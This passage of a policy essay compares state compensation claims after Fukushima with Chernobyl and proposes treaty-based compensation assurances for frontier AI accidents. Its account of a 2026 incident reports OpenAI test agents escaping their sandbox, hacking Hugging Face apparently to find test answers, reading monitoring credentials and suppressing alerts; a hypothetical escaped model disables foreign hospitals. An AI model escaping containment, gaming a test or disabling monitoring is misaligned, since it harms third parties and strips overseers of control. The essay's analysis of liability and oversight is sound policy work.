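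A government claiming compensation from Japan would have had to show that Japan had broken international law, and the plume alone was not enough to show that. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Does the Radiation from Japan Violate International Law* (March 2011) considered whether Japan was in breach because the radiation had crossed a border. It answered "In a word, No," on the grounds that almost nobody reads the duty to prevent damage abroad as a ban on all such damage.

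A state claiming compensation from Japan would have needed to prove a lack of due diligence. This would have been harder than for Chernobyl, where the Soviet state's own employees had broken Soviet rules during a test. The immediate cause at Fukushima was an earthquake, and a private company, TEPCO, ran the plant, so the state would have had to argue that Japanese regulators supervised TEPCO badly.

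There was good public evidence of fault in the Fukushima accident. *Fukushima and New Zealand v. France Nuclear Tests* (Yun, 2015) states that engineers had warned about flooding of the backup power systems, and that TEPCO knew by 2002 that its sea defences were inadequate. A commission of the Japanese parliament also blamed the country's regulators in a public report. In 1986, the Politburo kept the comparable account of the Soviet reactor's faults secret.

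Japan would have replied that the wave was far larger than expected. An international tribunal would not have had to follow the Japanese Supreme Court, but it would have had the same difficulty deciding whether better supervision would have prevented the plant from flooding.

### Courts that Japan's neighbours could have used

Japan had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, most recently in a declaration of July 2007. Under that declaration, a state could not sue Japan if it had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for that dispute, or less than twelve months before filing its case.

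Yun lists the countries around the Pacific that had accepted the court's jurisdiction and could therefore sue, including Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Philippines. South Korea, North Korea, China, Russia and the United States had not accepted it, so the countries nearest to the plant could not bring a case.

South Korea could have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, waited a year and then sued Japan over radiation. But Yun notes that South Korea, China and Russia all have territorial disputes with Japan. South Korea controls a group of small islands that Japan also claims, and Japan has repeatedly proposed sending that dispute to the court. If South Korea had accepted the court's jurisdiction without exceptions, Japan could have used that acceptance to sue over the islands.

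Yun also suggests that Japan could ask the court to drop a case because the plant no longer operates. The court ended New Zealand's case against France on similar grounds in 1974, after France promised to stop its nuclear tests in the atmosphere, as New Zealand had wanted. The comparison is weak for a damages claim, because closing a plant does not compensate a government for past losses.

States do sue Japan, and Japan has accepted a ruling against it. Australia took it to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over whaling in the Antarctic. Japan lost in 2014 and cancelled the programme, although it later began a new one.

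The neighbours also had a forum that did not depend on Japan's declaration. Japan, South Korea, China and Russia all belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to protect the marine environment. If two members have a dispute about that duty, either can generally take it to binding arbitration without the other's agreement. Since most of the caesium went into the Pacific, the convention was an obvious basis for a complaint. No West European government had a comparable option against the Soviet Union in 1986.

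The time and expense of a claim might still have put governments off. Suttenberg thinks that if a French nuclear accident contaminated Germany, Germany should win a claim against France, but would probably need years of complicated proceedings. Those two countries are close allies with long experience of settling disputes in court.

### The American sailors

US Navy sailors brought the largest known suit by foreigners. The aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* was off the Japanese coast in March 2011, helping survivors of the tsunami, and sailed through part of the plume. In December 2012 eight of its sailors sued TEPCO in a federal court in California, and hundreds of others from the relief effort later joined them. They argued that TEPCO had hidden how serious the release was, which led the navy to bring its ships too close, and they sought a fund of at least a billion dollars for medical care.

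The Convention on Supplementary Compensation came into force during the case, and TEPCO argued that only Japanese courts could now hear it. In 2017 an appeals court disagreed, because the convention did not apply to earlier accidents. Two years later the trial judge dismissed the case out of respect for Japan's compensation system. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2020. It also found that General Electric, which had designed the reactors, could not be liable under Japanese law.

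Like the two Viennese lawyers who sued over their hunting grounds in the 1980s, the sailors were told to sue in the country where the accident happened. This was much more reasonable advice in 2020 than in 1988, because TEPCO had paid out trillions of yen under Japanese law. In Japan the sailors would not have had to prove that TEPCO was careless, but they would have had to prove that radiation had made them ill. This would have been very difficult, because the Defense Department estimated the whole-body dose to the carrier's crew at less than a tenth of a millisievert.

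Miyazaki thinks such cases expose the limits of national and international law on nuclear compensation. They also show how little a government has to do for its own citizens. The United States could have taken up the sailors' complaint with Japan, but there is no sign that it did.

### South Korea's import ban

After the accident, 55 countries and territories restricted food from Japan. South Korea at first restricted only certain fish from certain areas. In September 2013, during the alarm over water leaking from the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. It also required extra tests on other Japanese food if inspectors found even a trace of caesium.

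Japan challenged these measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2015. WTO rules let a government restrict food imports to protect health, but the restriction must have a scientific basis and not limit trade more than necessary. A panel found for Japan in February 2018. It thought South Korea could have kept people's exposure below its limit of one millisievert a year simply by testing fish for caesium.

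In April 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body overturned the panel's main findings because the panel had in effect considered only South Korea's numerical limit. South Korea also wanted to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in an ordinary environment, and as low as was reasonably achievable. The Appellate Body did not find that the ban was scientifically justified, but its ruling left the ban in place.

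If South Korea had demanded damages, it would have had to prove a loss, a cause and a breach of law. Instead it banned the fish, so Japan had to go to court to challenge the ban. Japan spent four years on the case and lost, and its fishing industry bore the cost of the ban in the meantime.

### The tribunal that South Korea considered

On 13 April 2021 the Japanese government decided to release the treated water stored at the plant into the sea. The next day the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, told officials to look into asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to intervene, including by an urgent order. No government is known to have come closer to bringing an international case over Fukushima.

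Moon was trying to stop the release before it began, so there was not yet any harm to compensate. Even an urgent order might have achieved little. When Ireland asked the same tribunal in 2001 to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the judges refused but told the two governments to cooperate and exchange information.

South Korea never filed a case. Moon left office in May 2022, and his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, wanted better relations with Japan. Yoon's government sent its own experts to inspect the plant and accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion that the release plan met international safety standards. Busan residents had separately sued TEPCO in a local court to prevent the release, but the court dismissed their suit in August 2023, a week before the release began.

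### China's bans and the water release

TEPCO stores water that has touched melted fuel and filters it to remove most radioactive substances. It cannot filter out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so it dilutes the water with seawater until the tritium concentration is less than a fortieth of the Japanese legal limit. Monitoring has found no abnormal tritium levels in nearby waters or seafood, according to Japan Today's *170,000 tons of Fukushima plant treated water released in 3 years*.

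The release began on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. It had already banned food from ten prefectures. China Daily (2023), a state-owned newspaper, argued that day that Japan bore state responsibility under international law for the discharge. The Chinese government is not known to have made a claim on that basis.

Before the ban, China bought more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports. The two governments agreed in May 2025 to resume the trade, and in June China reopened its market to seafood from most of Japan. The first shipment, six tonnes of frozen scallops, left on 5 November, according to The Star's *Japan resumes seafood exports to China after Beijing eases 2023 ban* (2025).

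Two days later the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Japan might respond with force if China attacked Taiwan. On 19 November Japanese media reported that China was stopping the imports again. China said the water release needed more monitoring, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025). Nothing is known to have changed in the water during those two weeks, so the dispute over Taiwan is a much better explanation.

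The ban was still in effect a year later. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) lists it with China's limits on rare-earth exports and its warnings to tourists as part of the response to Takaichi. Relations showed some signs of a thaw by November 2026, when Takaichi was about to visit China for a summit. China had begun asking Japan to correct the remark about Taiwan rather than retract it, according to Japan Today's *Frosty China welcome likely for Japan PM due to Taiwan row* (2026).

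TEPCO continued to release the wastewater throughout. It finished the twenty-fifth batch on 13 November 2026, bringing the total to about 196,000 tonnes. Another 1.22 million tonnes were still in tanks at the end of October, according to Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026). The release is due to continue until 2051.

Japanese exporters have lost money because of the ban, and TEPCO has compensated many of them. By 5 August 2026 it had paid about 96.7 billion yen, or 608 million dollars, in around 1,100 cases of business losses from the release. Many of these cases involved scallops and sea cucumbers that sellers could not export to China and Hong Kong. Ignoring inflation, the total is nearly three times what West Germany paid its own people after Chernobyl. The head of Japan's fishing federation still called government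 support "insufficient for fishermen", according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026).

The largest known losses from the water release are in Japan, and a foreign government's decision caused many of them. Polish farmers were in a similar position in May 1986, when the European Community stopped buying their food.

### Why neighbours preferred trade measures

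A trade ban was easier than a claim for compensation. A government can impose a ban in a day, without going to court or showing that anyone has suffered a loss. It must be able to point to a risk, but even if the other state challenges the science, the ban usually stays in force during the dispute.

An import ban also addressed what worried people in South Korea and China. Their own farmland was clean, so contaminated food would reach them mainly through imports. Stopping those imports removed most of the fear and helped local fishermen persuade customers that their fish was safe. An import ban could do much less for Bavarian dairy farmers in 1986, because radioactive iodine had contaminated their own pastures.

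A government can also loosen a ban when relations improve and tighten it when they worsen, without openly saying so, as China's behaviour in November 2025 illustrates. A damages claim is much less flexible. Once China had named a sum, it would have had to pursue the claim or be seen to drop it.

Governments may also have worried that a ruling against Japan's discharge could be used against them. Japan's plan allows the release of up to 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year, and some nuclear plants in China and South Korea discharge more than that in normal operation. China had a further reason to avoid arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because it had refused to recognise a 2016 ruling in favour of the Philippines under that convention. There is no direct evidence that either concern was decisive.

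### Japan and the Soviet Union

| | Soviet Union after 1986 | Japan after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage abroad | Heavy losses in farming and trade | Little direct damage |
| Ability to pay | Short of hard currency, but able to pay modest claims | Able to pay |
| Information | Two days of silence and misleading accounts later | Extensive public data, with some serious lapses |
| Operator | State enterprise | Private company, under state control from 2012 |
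| Evidence of fault | Crew broke Soviet safety rules | Disputed failure to prepare for a large tsunami |
| International court | None without Soviet consent | Available to some states, with arbitration over pollution of the sea |
| Known response | Demands, a reservation of rights and food bans | Food bans and talk of a tribunal |

Japan was not poor, secretive or beyond the reach of every court, yet no state claimed compensation from it after Fukushima. Those obstacles therefore cannot be the only reasons governments do not claim. They may still have mattered in 1986, when governments had large losses and might have claimed if their prospects had been better.

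The Fukushima meltdown is a limited test of whether states will claim compensation for nuclear damage, because of the lack of damage abroad. The later release of water from the plant is more useful in one respect, because the Japanese government chose to do it and announced it more than two years ahead. Japan could not have blamed a tsunami for the release, and a claimant would not have had to show that officials had failed to supervise TEPCO. China called the release unlawful and had a route to arbitration, but it had no contaminated fish of its own for which to claim compensation.

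## Would a promise to compensate for AI accidents be invoked?

Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had promised its neighbours that it would pay for a nuclear accident. A state whose companies develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, could promise in writing to compensate other states for AI accidents. This promise, called a compensation assurance, might be either one sentence in a declaration or an entire treaty backed by a tribunal and money.

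The governments with the most reason to want a promise of compensation are those that agree to give up frontier AI themselves, for example under a treaty that confines it to a few supervised projects. An accident abroad could still harm them, and they would have little say over how the remaining developers test their systems. Austria was in a similar position in 1986, when caesium from Chernobyl fell on it even though it had no working nuclear power station.

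The promise costs almost nothing to make, so its value depends on what happens after an accident:

*value of the assurance = chance of an accident × chance that the state claims × chance that it receives payment × sum paid*

Suppose a state faces a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would cost it 200 million euros. If it would certainly claim and recover the full amount, a promise to compensate is worth 20 million euros. If it would claim only one time in five, and would then have an even chance of full payment, the promise is worth 2 million. No state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, which suggests that the chance of claiming may be low.

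### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in 2026 gives some idea of how governments might respond. In July OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents also gained access to five customer datasets.

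*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's 26 August report on the warnings it had received before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI published the report about five weeks after announcing the break-in.

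Hugging Face asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for computing power worth 100 million dollars. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Four days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but told CNN that he did not want to sue. According to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026), his company had only about 200 people and might lack the legal resources, and he thought AI needed more collaboration. The computing power was for building cyber defences, so the request was closer to one for an ex gratia payment than to a bill for damage.

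Fifteen American states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

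California wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state is also asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars, but it could count differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. In either case, these penalties would punish OpenAI without compensating Hugging Face.

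European officials also treated the break-in as a matter for regulators. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

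Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition leaves out models that a company is still using for research before putting them on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

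No foreign government appears to have sought compensation from OpenAI or the United States, partly because there was little for a foreign government to claim. The victim's parent company is American, although the founders are French and the French broadcaster RTL called the victim a French start-up in *Quand l'IA se rebelle* (2026). International law generally treats a company as a national of the country where it is registered, so France would have needed losses of its own, or losses to French customers. The break-in is therefore better evidence of how a victim and its regulators behave than of whether a government with hospitals out of action would claim.

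### A hospital outage across a border

Suppose a private company in one country (the home state) is testing a new model and copies of it escape. They spread through widely used server software into another country (the affected state), which has five million people and has given up frontier AI. Hospitals lose their records and booking systems for a week, and shops cannot take card payments for three days. Restoring the hospital systems and rescheduling operations costs 90 million euros. Shops lose another 100 million, excluding purchases that customers only postponed.

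Domestic compensation would probably reduce the pressure to claim from another state, as it did in 1986. If the hospitals are public, the government bears their costs from the start, so no group like the farmers would be demanding payment for them. The shops would seek payment from their insurers and then from the government.

Hospitals and shops could also sue the company, and they would have a much better chance than anyone suing the Chernobyl power station. A private company has no state immunity, and one that sells AI services widely probably has customers and bank accounts in the affected state. The two Viennese lawyers who sued over their hunting grounds failed because the Soviet Union had nothing in Austria that a court could seize. An easier civil suit helps the victims, but it also gives their government a reason to leave them to seek compensation themselves. The home state's promise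 would matter most if the same accident hit thirty countries and the company went bankrupt.

Attributing the accident to a state would be harder than in 1986, when the Soviet state owned the reactor and employed the crew. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is normally responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company was acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government contract for the test might be enough, but buying the company's products would not. Otherwise the affected state would have to show that the home state had supervised the company badly, which was also the difficulty with a claim against Japan over Fukushima.

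Showing a lack of care would also be harder after an AI accident than after Chernobyl, where the crew had broken Soviet safety rules. An AI company may have broken only its own policy, and if its home state has few binding rules, the state's officials may not have broken any.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It combines the precautionary principle, under which states should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, with the duty to protect the right to life. If a tribunal agreed, a home state with no rules for dangerous tests would be in breach of that obligation.

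The argument would give the affected state little help. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. Their case also rests on the danger of extinction, whereas this accident closed hospitals for a week. States owe human rights duties mainly to people under their own jurisdiction, so those duties are hard to apply to patients in another country.

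The Corfu Channel case might help the affected state more, because the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against other states does not depend on the kind of harm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts applied a similar idea to computer networks, but only as a voluntary norm. The word "knowingly" is again a problem, because a company's staff may know for weeks that a model is getting out, as OpenAI's did, without telling their government.

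The affected state would be no more able to take its claim to court than West Germany was, since neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction.

### Evidence on somebody else's computers

Sweden used isotopes in the Chernobyl fallout to narrow its source to a short list of sites within hours, but an AI system leaves no such physical evidence. Technicians at an affected hospital would see commands arriving from rented servers in several countries, and might well blame a criminal gang. The best record of what the model did would be in the AI company's logs, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that a victim may have to ask for them more than once.

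The logs may also be incomplete. During the July break-in, the agents read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

A duty to report accidents would help, but existing duties have gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not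 be.

If the affected state got complete logs, it would have better evidence of cause than any government had after Chernobyl, because it could compare the times of the model's commands with the minute each hospital's system failed. Until it had them, proving the cause would be much harder than in 1986.

Most of the loss would be easier to price than it was after Chernobyl. Hospitals would have invoices for repairs, and banks would know exactly when card payments stopped and started again. The affected state would not have to wait thirty years for caesium to decay before it could total its losses. But the shops' loss of 100 million euros would be largely pure economic loss, like the unsold German radishes, so more than half of the bill would be open to challenge.

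Deaths would be hard to attribute for the same reason as the cancers. Suppose that about 500 patients normally die in the country's hospitals in a week, and 540 die during the outage. Such a count typically varies by about 22 by chance, so an excess of 40 would be some evidence that the outage caused deaths, but not conclusive evidence. Even if the outage caused all 40, the probability that it caused any particular death would be 40 out of 540, or about 7 per cent. A few families could have stronger evidence, for instance if a doctor gave the wrong drug because a record was missing.

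### Depending on the state that caused the damage

In 1986 few Western governments depended on Soviet technology. Finland, which sent used reactor fuel back to the Soviet Union, was an exception. A state that has given up frontier AI would probably depend on foreign models for much of its administration and its defence against hackers. It might even need the home state's models to repair the hospitals. The home state could deter a compensation claim without threatening anything, because ministers in the affected state would know that slower security updates could leave them exposed to attack.

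Dependence on AI might also make a claim more attractive, because the government would have few other ways to respond to an accident. South Korea and China could stop buying Japanese fish after Fukushima, but a country that banned the AI running its hospitals would mainly hurt itself.

States harmed by an AI accident should fear setting a precedent less than states did in 1986, because a state without frontier AI developers need not worry about paying for their accidents. It might still hesitate to claim if its intelligence services break into foreign computers. Weaker fear may also not be enough to produce claims. Norway and Austria had little to fear from a precedent after Chernobyl, and neither is known to have claimed. The AI developer's home state would have more to fear, since paying one country would invite requests from every other country the model had reached.

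### What scholars have proposed

Most proposals start from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats it as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It notes that the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. That amount may be far less than the damage.

Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI developers be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout defends a cap on liability, arguing that bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway, so victims would be better off with a cap set well above the company's likely means and backed by compulsory insurance. Trout doubts that a cap much above 200 billion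 dollars would make developers any more careful. The 200 billion dollars is more than three times the latest official estimate of compensation for Fukushima.

Trout also expects insurers to act almost as regulators, because they would have to study rare accidents and inspect developers before setting a price. American nuclear insurers already inspect plants. The industry's own inspection body once sent its ignored warnings to a utility's board and the regulator, which helped get the utility's top executives dismissed. Trout calls the nuclear system a successful precedent, but no American reactor accident has tested it with losses on the scale of Chernobyl's.

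This scheme could make a claim between governments unnecessary if foreign hospitals could use it on the same terms as domestic ones. It would not help with losses above the cap unless the home state agreed to cover them.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) deals directly with harm that crosses borders. It considers strict liability, shared compensation funds and "channelling", which directs all claims to one responsible party. The model is again nuclear liability law. The Paris Convention now provides at least 700 million euros from the operator's insurance, 500 million from the operator's state and 300 million from the member states together.

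The hospital outage would cost 190 million euros, which the first layer would easily cover. If the same model did the same damage in each of thirty countries, the total would be 5.7 billion euros, nearly four times all three layers combined. Software can spread to thirty countries much faster than a radioactive cloud, so limits designed for reactors may be too low for AI.

Tran acknowledges the obstacles. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and whom to hold liable when, for example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. Rivalry between the United States and China would make any agreement harder. Tran does not propose a specific institution.

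Tran also worries that public money would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. The objection is weaker for a compensation assurance, because in return the home state would get other states' agreement to stay out of frontier AI. It could also recover its payments from the developer.

### Which terms would remove which obstacle

| Treaty term | Obstacle it removes | What could still go wrong |
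|---|---|---|
| Consent to a tribunal in advance | No court without the accused state's agreement | The state ignores the ruling |
| Strict liability of the home state, including for private developers | Attribution and proof of carelessness | Dispute over whether the AI system caused the loss |
| Duty to preserve and hand over logs | Evidence in the developer's hands | Missing or altered records |
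| Fixed sums | Long arguments over the value of the loss | Payments that are too high or too low |
| Money in escrow | Doubt that the state will pay | Too little money in the account |
| Independent body that files claims | Reluctance to confront a powerful state | Pressure on the body or its members |

An AI treaty could copy the strict liability in the 1972 space convention, which also covers private launches, but it would have to define an accident. A satellite crashing in Canada is easy to identify as an accident, but a hospital's computers can fail for many reasons.

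Fixed sums would work like West Germany's 15 pfennigs per litre of milk. Suppose the treaty set compensation at 300,000 euros for each day a hospital is without its main systems. If forty hospitals lost theirs for seven days, the total would be 84 million euros, close to the actual cost of 90 million. Nobody would have to examine invoices, and the sum could include something for deaths that no family could prove.

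In escrow, a neutral party holds the money and releases it when agreed conditions are met. This would most help a state that expects a refusal, as Britain did in 1986. The release must not depend on the home state's consent after the accident, because the home state could then still refuse to pay. Ukraine's compensation system is the opposite, since it has registered many claims but has no money to pay them.

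An independent claims body is the least familiar term and perhaps the most useful. The West German government would have had to confront Moscow to present a claim, whereas its farmers only had to fill in a form. A body that filed claims automatically would make claiming easier for a government, closer to what it was for the farmers. Ministers could tell the home state that the decision to claim was not theirs. If they kept the power to withdraw a claim, however, the home state could press them to use it.

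A deadline like the one Canada met for Cosmos 954 would also help, because it would stop a government from putting off the decision for years, as Britain did.

A home state would accept some of these terms more readily than others. Strict liability costs little if nobody claims, while escrow ties up money from the start and an independent body makes claims much more likely. A government negotiating for an assurance could learn a lot from which terms the home state resists.

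### Objections

A promise to compensate might be useful even if no one invokes it. A state that has promised to pay for accidents has a reason to make its developers carry insurance, keep logs and stop a test when an alarm goes off. Those rules could prevent an accident, and other states might adopt them. This is a good argument for signing even a modest treaty. But the incentive depends on somebody expecting a claim, and a finance ministry that knew no state had claimed compensation after Chernobyl might expect to pay almost nothing.

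A powerful state may also refuse to pay, even if it has signed a promise to do so. In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and never paid. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government. Escrow protects a claimant only up to the amount in the account.

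States that gave up frontier AI in exchange for the promise could also respond by taking it up again. That threat would be serious in the first year or two, but much less so after a decade without the necessary engineers and computing equipment.

Finally, two nuclear accidents are weak evidence of what governments would do about AI. Even if states claimed compensation after half of all serious accidents, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no claim after two in a row. Many governments decided not to claim after each accident, but they faced the same accused state and watched one another, so their decisions are not independent evidence.

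Neither accident tested a promise of compensation made in advance. The crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in Canada did, and Canada recovered half of what it claimed. But Canada did not depend on Soviet technology, so its claim is a poor guide to whether a state would seek compensation from a country that damaged its hospitals and also supplied their software.
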